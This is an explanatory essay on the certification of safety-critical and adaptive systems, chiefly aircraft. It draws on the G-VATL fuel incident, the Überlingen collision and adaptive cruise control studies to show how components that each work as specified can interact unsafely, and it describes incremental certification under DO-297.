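# Unsafe interactions between certified components and the certification of adaptive systems

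## What does it mean to certify a system, and when is a system adaptive?

Certification is an authority's judgement, based on claims, evidence and argument, that a system's risk is acceptable. An airliner must be certified before it may carry passengers, and road vehicles, medical devices and industrial machines go through comparable approvals. The judgement concerns a whole system, but most manufacturers assemble theirs from parts designed by other firms, which would like one approval to serve for many customers. Parts that are each safe alone can become dangerous in combination, because safety depends on how they interact with one another, their users and the physical world. Some systems also keep changing after approval. They reconfigure themselves, connect to equipment their designers never saw, or learn from experience, so the system in use differs somewhat from the one the authority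 examined.

### From hazards to approval

A hazard is a system state or condition that can lead to harm in some circumstances. For example, a car whose brakes have failed is in a hazardous state even when there is nothing in its path to hit. Engineers look for hazards rather than directly for accidents, partly because, as Rushby (2007) points out in *Just-in-Time Certification*, the broad conditions that could contribute to an accident are fewer and easier to find than the exact circumstances of every possible accident.

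Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Most certification regimes require worse outcomes to be rarer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies this rule to "failure conditions", which arise from failures or errors and affect the aircraft or the people in or near it. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on showing that a large aircraft's equipment is safe, sets a permitted frequency for each grade of severity.

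| Grade of failure condition | Typical effect on people other than the flight crew | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less (no proof required) |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
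| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

("Hazardous" is thus a particular grade in aviation, narrower than the ordinary sense of posing a hazard.)

The work proceeds from the whole aircraft down to its parts and then back up. Engineers first determine what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed or misbehaved, and grade how severe the result would be. The grade determines the safety requirements. For example, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, and the probability of that condition must stay within the limit in the table. Engineers then analyze whether the proposed design meets the requirements. They use fault tree analysis to work backwards from a bad outcome to the combinations of failures that would produce it, and failure modes and effects analysis to work forwards from the failure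 of each component to its consequences. They also check whether failures that the calculation treats as independent are in fact independent, since one leak or design error can disable two supposedly separate channels.

When the design is final, the manufacturer assesses each system as built, and then the aircraft as a whole. The last step is needed because the regulation requires manufacturers to consider systems both separately and in relation to other systems. The official process therefore considers interactions, but it may not find them. The manufacturer then submits its results as evidence of compliance, and the authority decides whether the aircraft complies.

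### Following a standard or making a case

Applicants organise that evidence in two main ways. Under standards-based certification, the applicant follows a prescribed process and produces prescribed documents and test results. The leading example is DO-178C, the industry guideline for software on commercial aircraft, which lists 71 objectives for the most critical software. Under goal-based certification, the applicant writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The idea began in Britain after inquiries into several petrochemical disasters.

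Both approaches involve claims about what could go wrong and how much risk is tolerable, evidence from analyses and tests, and an argument connecting the evidence to the claims. A standard leaves most of the claims and the argument unwritten. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, gives the example of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, which required demanding tests for critical software to show that each condition in a program's decisions can by itself change the outcome. It is unclear whether passing these tests is supposed to show that the testing was adequate, the requirements were good, or the program contains no unintended functions.

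A safety case must make explicit claims about such points. For example, it might claim that the requirements for a piece of software correctly represent the requirements for the system around it. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, splits this into two smaller claims: everything the system needs appears correctly in the software requirements, and nothing appears there that the system does not need. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence or a further split, so a reviewer who disagrees can identify the step they dispute.

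It would be a mistake to conclude that standards do not work. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to software that failed to meet its requirements, though they had traced some to faulty requirements, which lie outside what DO-178C covers. That is an impressive record, but it is hard to credit it to particular items in the standard. When analysts used automated tools to inspect aircraft software from the two most critical levels, they found significant numbers of anomalies and no discernible difference between the levels, although the higher one requires more testing. (Rushby suggests that some suppliers may simply use the same development process for both.)

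Standards also rely on past experience. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, argues that they suit conservative fields, where committees can incorporate the lessons of earlier systems, better than fields where innovation outpaces experience. Safety cases, in turn, are vulnerable to people's tendency to look for confirmation of what they already believe. There is also no generally agreed method for judging the strength of an argument when its steps fall short of proof, as they nearly always do.

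### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failure conditions looks arbitrary. It turns on a guess about how many ways an aircraft can fail. The underlying aim is that nobody should expect such a condition to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby gives a derivation that starts from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

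100 × 3,000 × 33 = 9,900,000, or about 10⁷ flight hours.

If the fleet is to get through its life without a catastrophe, the combined rate of all catastrophic failure conditions can be no more than about one in 10⁷ hours. Now suppose that hazard analysis reveals ten such conditions in each of ten systems, which makes a hundred. An equal share for each is

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The official history explains the division by a hundred differently. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Checking every hazard against that total was laborious, so they assumed no more than a hundred catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share.

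The figure of a hundred is an assumption. An aircraft with a thousand such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a combined rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Any one condition at the limit has about a 1 per cent chance of occurring somewhere in the fleet's 10⁷ hours, which fits the words "not expected", but if all hundred are at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes is one. The limit therefore meets the regulation's requirement for each condition, but meets it for the whole aircraft only if most conditions stay well below the limit. The calculation also leaves out any unsafe interaction that no analyst has foreseen, because it is not among the hundred.

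In its guidance, the FAA treats the probability figures as aids to engineering judgement, not as goals for accident rates, and warns that meeting 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. It keeps the old values because aircraft designed under the full set of requirements, including the ban on catastrophic single failures, have proved acceptably safe in service.

Software fits the scheme badly. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can test one program for long enough to observe a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby puts the practical limit for measuring or predicting software failure rates at about 10⁻³, which is a million times higher than the target. Authorities make up the difference with evidence about how carefully people wrote and checked the program. That evidence affects how confident we should be that the program is correct, but converting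 that confidence into a failure rate takes an argument that the standards mostly leave out.

### The assumption of a finished system

The discussion so far assumes a definite system to analyse. Rushby writes that the conventional process considers only "entire, fixed, and finished systems". *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) found the same assumption throughout civil aviation, which requires developers to completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation begins.

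To certify a system, people have to anticipate the circumstances that can arise between it and its surroundings, and show that none poses an unacceptable risk. There are too many circumstances to examine one by one, so analysts group similar ones together. If the system may still change, they have to repeat the analysis for every form it could take. For this reason, authorities restrict what a manufacturer may change after approval.

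Practice has drifted away from the premise even in systems that do not learn or adapt. In 2007, Rushby doubted that it held for ordinary airliners, because outsourcing and off-the-shelf components had left the firm that assembles the aircraft, let alone the authority, without a full view of what was inside. Schneider, Reich and colleagues at Germany's Fraunhofer institute for software engineering argue more broadly in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) that current safety standards date from a time when most systems were closed and had little automation, and give too little guidance for machines that cooperate and act autonomously.

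### A ladder of departures

Systems vary in how far they depart from the ideal of a finished system. The features below run roughly from what an assessor can know in advance to what nobody can, although real systems often combine several.

The lowest level of adaptation is configuration at installation or when the software loads. In many modern aircraft, several functions share one computer, and a configuration file determines how much memory and processor time each function receives and which functions may exchange data. Rushby reported in 2007 that these files could run to 50,000 lines. An error in the file can disrupt many programs at once, even if engineers have assessed every program on the computer. Testing is difficult because there are many possible configurations, while any individual system may configure itself only once. But the configuration exists before the first flight, so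 someone can check it by then.

At the next level of adaptivity, a system switches among known modes while it runs. Flight controllers have long done this through gain scheduling, taking their settings from a prepared table according to, for example, airspeed. Engineers have already analysed every mode the system can enter. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the FAA, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) judged that the standard methods can verify gain-scheduled controllers.

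Definitions differ on whether gain scheduling makes a system adaptive. Jacklin's *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008) treats it as a partial form of adaptive control. Wilkinson and colleagues exclude it because they call a system adaptive only if it uses feedback about its own performance to alter its behaviour, whereas gain scheduling looks up prepared values. Their definition suits control engineering, but a wider one is more useful for certification, because an assessor faces difficulty as soon as anything is left open at approval. In this wider sense, a system is adaptive if it settles part of its structure, parameters or behaviour after approval, while in service. This includes gain scheduling, though as an easy case.

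Connections to unknown partners are harder to certify. An open system connects in service to partners that its designers did not individually know, as when a farmer couples a tractor to another maker's baler. In aviation, equipment that only detects an approaching aircraft is prone to false alarms because it has no information about where that aircraft is going. Rushby described future equipment that would read the other aircraft's flight plan, or even its current autopilot settings. It would give better warnings, but it would depend on data from a machine that the equipment's own assessors had never examined and that might be faulty. Schneider and colleagues think the main obstacle is that nobody knows the partner's safety-related properties beforehand. They consider this a bigger obstacle than the reliability of the communication link.

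At a still higher level, the system computes its behaviour at runtime from a goal and a model of its surroundings. A robot may plan a schedule on the assumption that conditions will be favourable, monitor its progress, and replan when events depart from the schedule. An assessor can inspect the planning software and its models, but not the plans, because they do not exist yet.

The most adaptive systems learn in service. A learning flight controller continually measures how the aircraft responds, compares this with the intended response and adjusts its own parameters. If damage changes the way the aircraft handles, the controller can retune itself for a condition that no table covers. Such a controller is adaptive because it keeps learning after approval. A neural network that engineers train during development and freeze before release is a fixed system, however hard it may be to verify.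 Jacklin reported in 2008 that learning controllers had not reached commercial use and gave the certification process as the reason. Eight years later, Wilkinson and colleagues listed military and experimental uses, including a guided bomb and a small unmanned model of an airliner, but still no commercial aircraft. They also noted that engineers must know such a controller's learning history to predict how it will perform, and two aircraft that were identical when they left the factory may have different learning histories.

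## How can parts that each work as specified form an unsafe whole?

Even a system that never changes can behave in ways its designers did not foresee if they examined its parts separately. In an interaction failure, the whole system behaves unsafely even though each part behaves as specified. Real accidents seldom fit this definition perfectly, because investigators usually also find a broken part or a person who acted too late. Often, though, those faults alone would have done little harm, and the danger came from how the rest of the system responded.

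### Two routes to failure

Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior* describes two ways a system can fail even after engineers have verified every component and verified that the assembled design has all the properties they required.

The engineers may have left out a requirement. They verified properties P, Q and R, but safety also depended on a property S that nobody thought of. They would have found the problem if they had tried to verify S. S is especially easy to miss when the vocabulary used to describe the components cannot express it. For example, a car's specification covers its speed, braking and distance from the car ahead, but those terms cannot describe a traffic jam, which is a property of many cars.

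Alternatively, the engineers may have had the right requirement but overlooked an interaction. Write A‖B for components A and B operating together, and ⊢ for "satisfies". The engineers establish that

A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q,

but with all three operating together,

A‖B‖C ⊬ P.

A and B behave correctly, and C satisfies Q. But C can also do something that Q does not cover, perhaps when it fails, and this disrupts the interaction between A and B. The proof of P was sound, but it rested on an unstated assumption that nothing like C would interfere. Rushby says this is why the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

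The two routes need different remedies. More testing against the existing requirements can reveal an overlooked interaction, provided the tests include C, but it will not reveal a missing requirement.

### Shared computers

Components can interfere with each other because they run on the same computer. Rushby gives the example of two programs, one sending messages and the other receiving them. An engineer who verifies the sender assumes that the receiver may lose a message, duplicate one or reply unpredictably. The engineer does not normally allow for the receiver overwriting the sender's memory, altering its instructions or taking all the processor's time. If the two programs share a processor without adequate isolation, a fault in the receiver can cause any of these problems. The proof about the sender is then of little use, because the program in memory may no longer be the one the engineer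 verified.

This hypothetical example shows why aircraft that run several functions on one computer need partitioning, which isolates software components so that one can't corrupt another or take its computing time. Partitioning blocks only unintended interactions. The programs still have to exchange data, and that data may be wrong.

### Misleading data and health signals

An autopilot relies on airspeed readings from an air data system. Partitioning ensures that a fault in the air data system cannot destroy the autopilot's program, but the autopilot must still handle the bad readings. It may detect them and switch to another source, perhaps with reduced performance. Whatever depends on the autopilot must then cope with that reduced performance. Rushby points out that if each of *n* components can degrade in *m* ways, an analyst may have to consider *mⁿ* combinations. Ten components with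 three degraded modes each give 59,049. Degradation can also cascade, as when one component's reduced performance forces a second into a degraded mode, which then degrades the first further.

An Airbus A340, registered G-VATL, had this kind of trouble on 8 February 2005, near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London with 311 people on board. One engine lost power in Dutch airspace, and a few minutes later a second began to lose power too. The aircraft still carried more than 25 tonnes of fuel, but the tanks that fed those two engines were empty. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*, the official British investigation (Barnett, 2007), reconstructs how this happened without a timely warning to the crew.

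Two identical computers controlled the fuel system and automatically moved fuel from the centre, tail and outer wing tanks into the inner wing tanks, which feed the engines. Each computer monitored itself and calculated a health level, from 0 for no faults to 7 for the worst. The healthier one became the master, and only the master could command the pumps and valves. Almost eight hours before the first engine lost power, the master lost its ability to send those commands, and its data links to the warning system also failed. The second computer should have taken over but did not, probably because earlier faults had left it with a worse health level than the master's. Barnett could not establish either level.

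The health scale made such an outcome possible. It put a computer whose command outputs had failed at level 4, and one that had lost an input from the fuel gauges at level 5, which was less healthy. In principle, a master that could not send any commands could therefore outrank a standby whose commands all worked but whose fuel readings were doubtful. Faults were also so common on this type of aircraft that crews expected a fault message from one of the fuel computers on about half of their flights. They usually reset the computer and carried on.

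Separate electronics produced a backup low-fuel signal, but the flight warning computer was programmed to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed. One fuel computer was still sending data, so the warning computer ignored the signal.

The same half-failed state confused the pilots after they had discovered the empty tanks. They opened valves to let the other tanks supply the failing engine, and it recovered. They also began to transfer fuel manually. The fuel moved, but the arrows that normally show a transfer did not appear on the display, because only the master computer could generate them. The pilots concluded that much of their fuel was unusable and diverted to Amsterdam, where they landed safely on three engines.

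This was only partly an interaction failure, because the master's outputs had failed and a software error had disabled a cross-check that should have shut the master down. But the warning computer treated the backup signal as its designers had intended, and investigators found no faults when they later tested the fuel and warning computers on the bench. The designers had provided for one or two failed fuel computers, but not properly for a master that could no longer act while its partner kept sending data.

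Barnett recommended that Airbus make the backup warning sound regardless of the state of the other fuel systems, and that a computer with failed outputs never be master. He also pointed to a gap in the European rules, which required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and helicopters but not on large airliners.

### The plant

Components can also affect each other without exchanging data. If two controllers act on the same plant (the physical equipment or process they control, such as an engine or a vehicle), each changes the conditions under which the other works.

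Rushby illustrates this with a jet engine and its thrust reverser, which redirects thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. While the reverser's doors are unlatched, the engine must deliver no more than idle thrust, or it could blow the doors off. The reverser's controller therefore needs to send the engine's controller a signal requesting idle thrust. If the designers left this signal out, an analyst could check that every message between the two controllers has the right format and arrives on time, and find nothing wrong. To discover that a message is missing, the analyst needs a model of the doors and the thrust acting on them.

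Rushby's slides on just-in-time certification add the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost in 1996. Rushby attributes the loss to differences between Ariane 5 and Ariane 4, for which engineers had originally written part of the software. That software was based on assumptions about the rocket's flight that held for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5.

Partitioning does not protect against interactions of this kind. Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior* mentions Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks, which no data-flow diagram would have connected. In the 2000 crash, debris from a burst tyre struck the wing and fuel poured from a ruptured tank.

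### Conflicting instructions to people

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both were flying at about 36,000 feet under the control of an air traffic controller in Zurich. Both carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that first alerts pilots to nearby traffic and then, if the danger persists, advises them to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that they initially advise one crew to climb and the other to descend.

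The times below come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official report by Germany's air accident investigators.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev's crew start to descend; TCAS advises them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
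| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not take it in |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The captain's view matched their operations manual, which gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The Boeing's crew had learned to follow TCAS, and did so.

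Either the controller or TCAS alone might have prevented the accident. According to the BFU, the controller's late instruction would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS would normally have increased the distance between the aircraft if both crews had obeyed it. This matches Rushby's second route quite closely. A and B are the two aircraft with their TCAS units, C is the controller, and P is the property that the aircraft miss each other. A and B together normally achieve P, and the controller can keep aircraft apart by giving instructions, but that night the three together put both aircraft into a descent.

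TCAS was little help after that. It can reverse its advice during an encounter, but only if the aircraft have already passed each other in altitude by more than 100 feet. These two were descending together and never met that condition. The advice to the Boeing's crew to descend faster reduced the remaining difference in altitude. TCAS also had no automatic link to the controller, who believed he had solved the problem and turned to another aircraft approaching a nearby airport.

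The controller had not noticed the conflict in time, and the BFU lists his late instruction among the immediate causes. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Some parts of this system therefore fell short of their specification. But the conflict between the controller and TCAS had a separate cause in the rules, which the BFU found incomplete and partly contradictory. The international documents allowed pilots more discretion than TCAS could safely accommodate, and the manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control.

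Three months after the accident, the investigators recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS advisories even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In 2004 they also recommended sending the advisories automatically to controllers, so that controllers would know what the pilots were about to do.

### Feedback between identical parts

The parts need not give conflicting advice, or even differ from one another. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to maintain a chosen gap behind the car ahead. (Despite the name, an ordinary cruise controller of this type follows a fixed rule and learns nothing in service.) Suppose that whenever the car ahead slows down briefly, the controller slows its own car by 1.1 times as much. If the leader slows by 1 m/s, the first follower slows by 1.1 m/s, and its driver will hardly notice the difference. But the second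 follower responds to the first, the third responds to the second, and so on. The dip at the *n*th follower is

1 m/s × 1.1ⁿ,

which comes to about 1.6 m/s at the fifth follower, 2.6 m/s at the tenth and 6.7 m/s at the twentieth. With a factor of 0.9 instead of 1.1, the tenth car would slow by only 0.35 m/s.

A line of cars is string stable if disturbances shrink as they travel along it, and string unstable if they can grow. Testing one car behind a leader driving at constant speed is not enough to establish string stability, because the car may settle at the correct gap and still magnify changes in the leader's speed.

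Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, investigated seven car models from the 2018 model year, made by two manufacturers. They could not inspect the software, so they drove each car behind a leader that changed speed in set patterns and fitted a standard model to the results. Leaving out sensor delay, the model is

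acceleration = *k*₁(*s* − *η* − *t v*) + *k*₂(*u* − *v*),

where *s* is the gap, *η* the gap at standstill, *t* the desired time gap, *v* the car's own speed and *u* the speed of the car ahead. The first term corrects errors in the gap and the second corrects differences in speed. If one works out how this rule passes on speed oscillations of every frequency, none of them grows provided that

*k*₁*t*² + 2*k*₂*t* ≥ 2.

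A longer time gap and a stronger response to differences in speed therefore both help. For one of the tested sedans at its shortest setting, the fitted values (*k*₁ = 0.052, *k*₂ = 0.338, *t* = 0.82 seconds) give about 0.59, far below 2. With these values, the worst oscillation would grow by a factor of about 1.13 per car. Adding the fitted sensor delay of just under a second raises the factor to about 1.28.

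All seven models were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following settings. Gunter and colleagues then put seven identical sedans of the type just described in a line behind a lead car at 50 mph, all at the shortest setting. The leader slowed to 44 mph. Each follower slowed more than the one ahead of it, and the last fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control could operate, so the system disengaged and the driver had to take over. The 6 mph dip had grown to about 25 mph, an average growth factor of about 1.23 per car.

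The fitted model had predicted a milder result, with the last car slowing only to about 33 mph. Some simulations of other lines of cars ended in collisions, but they left out real cars' emergency braking, so they are weak evidence about crashes. The road test is better evidence of a hazard because it shows that a small disturbance at the front can cause a car further back to suddenly return control to its driver.

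These measurements describe particular cars of their time, and other studies have more mixed results. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, also found that a 2015 electric car was string unstable, but calculated that moderately long lines of such cars could still damp some disturbances. A later review, *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), describes several further experiments that found instability, including one with five cars from four manufacturers. It also reports that stability depends heavily on the time gap, with short settings producing instability and longer ones promoting stability. The seven 2018 models were unstable even at gaps of about two seconds, although disturbances generally grew more slowly at that setting.

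None of this shows that cruise control makes traffic worse, because human drivers also cause waves of braking, and Gunter and colleagues caution that the commercial systems may still do better than people. They also cite an experiment in which changing one part improved the whole. A single autonomous car, driven to smooth the flow, eliminated stop-and-go waves on a ring track.

String instability is an example of Rushby's first route. Requiring each car to keep a safe distance does not ensure that disturbances shrink along a line of cars, so somebody has to require that separately.

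### Does it help to call these failures emergent?

Engineers often call such failures emergent. Emergent behaviour usually means behaviour of a whole that is not found in its individual parts, or was not predicted from them. These are different ideas. No single car contains a traffic jam, however well we understand jams, but whether anyone predicted the jam depends on what they knew.

*Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, a policy paper from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, describes emergent properties as ones that no single element accounts for and that designers may not have expected. It adds that complexity depends on the nature of the interactions, not on how many there are. The trouble in G-VATL's fuel system supports this, as it involved only a handful of computers.

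Theorists distinguish between strong and weak emergence. In Rushby's account, strong emergence involves the whole affecting its parts, as when a flock of birds flows around an obstacle and each bird responds to its neighbours' movements. It is not obvious that anyone could compute the behaviour of the whole from that of the parts. Under weak emergence, this is possible, but only by simulation, because no accurate description of the system is simpler than the system itself.

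Rushby suspects that, for engineering failures, talk of emergence is "more glitter than substance". He argues that weak emergence is just a name for behaviour that current theories do not explain, and that even apparently strong cases can turn out to be explainable. For example, traffic jams look emergent only until the model of each car includes the rule that a faster car in heavy traffic cannot overtake and has to brake. More sophisticated models also predict jams that form with no visible cause. On this view, engineering failures come from ignorance about what the system should do, what its components can do, or how they interact.

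The view designers take of emergence affects how they try to prevent unsafe behavior. If strong emergence is real in engineered systems, analyzing the parts will never be enough, and designers must monitor the whole system in operation and limit the damage when it behaves unsafely. If emergence is weak, they can simulate the whole system beforehand, though they learn only about the situations they simulate. If the problem is ignorance, they can try to reduce it. Rushby mentions a proposal by Vinerbi, Bondavalli and Lollini to record how well engineers understand each component, work out how gaps in understanding combine, and replace a component that contributes too much uncertainty. Designers can also remove unneeded functions from components they buy, and use hazard analyses such as STPA that examine how components control one another.

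The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz classifies emergent behaviour in systems of systems, which are groups of independently built and managed systems that together provide a function, such as aircraft and air traffic control. He asks whether the behaviour is beneficial or detrimental, and whether designers expected it. Designers can use rules to prevent harmful behaviour that they expect. Unexpected harmful behaviour is harder to prevent, because someone has to notice it in operation before anyone can write a rule for it. The Überlingen accident shows how an unexpected behaviour can become an expected one. The international operating procedures had not dealt with a TCAS advisory that contradicted a controller, and after the accident the investigators could propose a rule for that situation.

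Rushby's view seems the most useful of these for certification, because it directs attention to things people can find out. But ignorance is not the whole explanation. Researchers had published string-stable designs for cruise control well before 2018, and anyone who compared the TCAS documents could have found the contradictions in them. In such cases, the knowledge did not reach the people who could have acted on it, or they had no obligation to use it.

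There is also a limit to how far safety analysis can be divided among components. Black and Koopman, whom Rushby discusses, observe that "collision" has no meaning for a brake or a steering unit alone. They propose giving each component local goals that together amount to the system's safety goal, except for an unknown remainder X that the local goals miss, and then making X as small as possible. Rushby objects that this oversimplifies how local goals combine when components interact. The cruise controllers support his objection, because every car can meet its local goal of keeping its distance while X still includes everything that happens along the line of cars.

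### Complexity and coupling

Rushby notes that his diagnosis closely resembles that of the sociologist Charles Perrow in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow explained accidents in systems such as nuclear plants by two characteristics. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor readily understand. Tight coupling means there is little slack, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. In systems with both, Perrow regarded serious accidents as normal, meaning that we should expect them sooner or later.

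The two characteristics help explain why G-VATL landed safely and the aircraft at Überlingen did not. The interactions in the A340's fuel system were confusing, and the pilots misunderstood them until the end of the flight. But the fuel took hours to run low, and the pilots restored the second engine by opening a valve by hand. At Überlingen, the crews had 36 seconds between the first contradictory advice and the collision. In a line of cars, the time gap between vehicles measures how tightly they are coupled, so lengthening it tends to help.

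In both aviation cases, the dangerous interaction involved equipment that designers had added for safety: a second fuel computer, a backup warning and a collision avoidance system. An extra safeguard protects against the failures its designers had in mind, but it also adds a component that can interact with the rest.

Rushby is more hopeful than Perrow that engineers can reduce both characteristics. He suggests that one way is to make components more autonomous, so that each pursues its own goals and depends less on the exact behaviour of the others. He concedes that this may make the system harder to design, because intelligent components can work against the system's goals. His example is the pilots of Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

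If engineers write down what each component guarantees and what it assumes about the others, Rushby expects tight coupling and interactive complexity to appear as excessively complicated assumptions and guarantees. These could warn an assessor of danger before an accident, but only for interactions that somebody has thought to write down.

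## How does certification by increments work?

Incremental certification means approving parts or changes separately and reusing those approvals when assessing the whole system. Aviation authorities allow this only within limits. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but Rushby points out that it has no provision for certifying, for example, an operating system separately from a specific aircraft that uses it.

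The usual reason given for the restriction is that safety is a property of the whole system. Rushby agrees that it is, but thinks this explains less than it seems to, because an authority could still judge the whole mainly by an argument built from separately approved parts. He attributes the restriction to the state of the art. Engineers do not yet design systems so that the safety of the whole follows from that of the parts, and existing methods for combining proofs leave out matters that certification must consider, such as interactions through the plant.

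The FAA can approve some equipment separately from the aircraft by granting an authorisation under a technical standard order (TSO), which sets minimum performance for a type of equipment such as an autopilot. The aircraft manufacturer still needs approval to install it. Software alone does not qualify. In Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005), a certification manager at Honeywell explained that an operating system could not get a TSO authorisation because these orders cover avionics functions and their hardware. Its supplier therefore had to resubmit the evidence for every new customer, or trace it back through an earlier approval and justify using it again.

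### Credit for reusable software

The FAA's advisory circular *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which the agency still listed as active in August 2025, gave such suppliers another option. For each objective of DO-178B, the supplier states whether it wants full, partial or no credit, what it assumes, what evidence it has, and what work it leaves to the integrator, the firm that combines the component with other software and hardware.

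Full credit means the integrator has nothing left to do. If any work remains, the credit is only partial, even if the supplier has specified that work exactly. Credit also depends on whether the supplier's assumptions hold. If the supplier assumed a certain compiler and the integrator uses another, the integrator loses credit for the objectives that depended on that assumption.

The FAA writes an acceptance letter only after it has approved a product containing the component. If another manufacturer then uses the same component, unchanged and within its stated limits, the FAA does not review the supplier's evidence again unless the new use raises a safety or performance concern. But acceptance in one project does not count as approval in another, and any change to the component invalidates the letter.

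A supplier can show that its operating system schedules programs as specified, but not that a particular set of programs will finish on time on a particular processor. The integrator therefore still has to analyse timing, memory use and the exchange of data between components, and test the software on the actual hardware. The supplier usually cannot show that its design decisions are harmless to an aircraft it knows nothing about either, so the integrator has to check those too.

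Users must also report problems in service, since a fault in one aircraft may be present in every other aircraft with the same component. If the FAA orders a correction to any system that contains the component, the component may lose its reusable status.

Rushby wrote in 2007 that this guidance and the guidance on shared computers, described below, fell far short of letting authorities certify components separately. That seems fair, because the letter saves the FAA from reviewing the same evidence twice but does not establish that the component is safe in its next aircraft.

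### From module to aircraft

The most developed form of incremental certification applies to integrated modular avionics, in which several aircraft functions share computers instead of each having its own. The industry guideline is DO-297, published in the United States in 2005 and in Europe as ED-124 in 2007. Its users have to show that the functions are as well isolated from one another as they would be on separate computers.

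DO-297 divides certification into tasks, the first four of which lead to approval of a new system. A module is a shared resource, such as a computer with its operating system. An application is a program that performs an aircraft function or part of one. A platform is one or more modules that together can run applications.

| Task | What the applicant shows | What passes forward | What is still open |
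|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Module | The module provides its services and keeps applications apart | Evidence about the module and instructions for using it | Whether particular applications suit it |
| 2. Application | The application works and stays within the platform's limits | Evidence about the application and a statement of the resources it needs | Whether all the applications fit together |
| 3. System | The full set of applications stays within the limits, and the configuration gives each what it needs | Evidence about the integrated system | Whether it works in the aircraft |
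| 4. Aircraft | The installed system works with the rest of the aircraft | Support for approving this installation | Later changes and other aircraft |

The module's usage domain links these tasks. It is an exhaustive list of the conditions under which the manufacturer's guarantees hold, such as permitted settings and rules for use. The manufacturer also states the temperatures, vibration and other physical conditions for which it has qualified the module. An integrator who installs the module in a cabinet hotter than the stated temperatures cannot rely on the manufacturer's tests.

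Suppose a computer divides its time into cycles of 100 milliseconds, and three applications need 40, 30 and 20 milliseconds of each cycle. Each fits on its own, and together they use 90. A fourth application that needs 15 milliseconds can also pass Task 2, but it brings the total to 105, so the system fails Task 3. If the fourth needed only 5 milliseconds, it would fit, and the manufacturer would then have to determine how much of the earlier testing to repeat.

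Certification by increments depends on what DO-297 calls composability, which means that adding an application does not invalidate any requirement engineers have already verified for the others. With robust partitioning and a suitable configuration, the manufacturer can claim this property and avoid retesting every application on the complete system. *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), allows applicants to integrate and verify applications independently on this basis.

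It also notes an exception for applications whose functions depend on one another, as those of the fuel and warning computers on G-VATL did. Engineers still have to check how such applications affect each other.

Tasks 5 and 6 apply after the first approval. Under Task 5, the developer of a changed component works out what the change affects, then reintegrates the component and repeats the affected tests. Under Task 6, a manufacturer that wants to reuse a component has to show that the old evidence suits the new project. DO-297 encourages developers to prepare for this from the start by packaging each component's evidence separately.

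### What the authorities will accept

The American and European authorities have disagreed about what form the credit should take. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) offers optional acceptance letters for modules and applications, but not for complete systems or their installation. The FAA issues a letter only for a component that is part of an actual aircraft or engine project, and normally only after that project is complete. Applicants must meet the objectives of the first four tasks whether or not they want a letter, and the FAA accepts each higher level only after it has accepted the parts beneath it.

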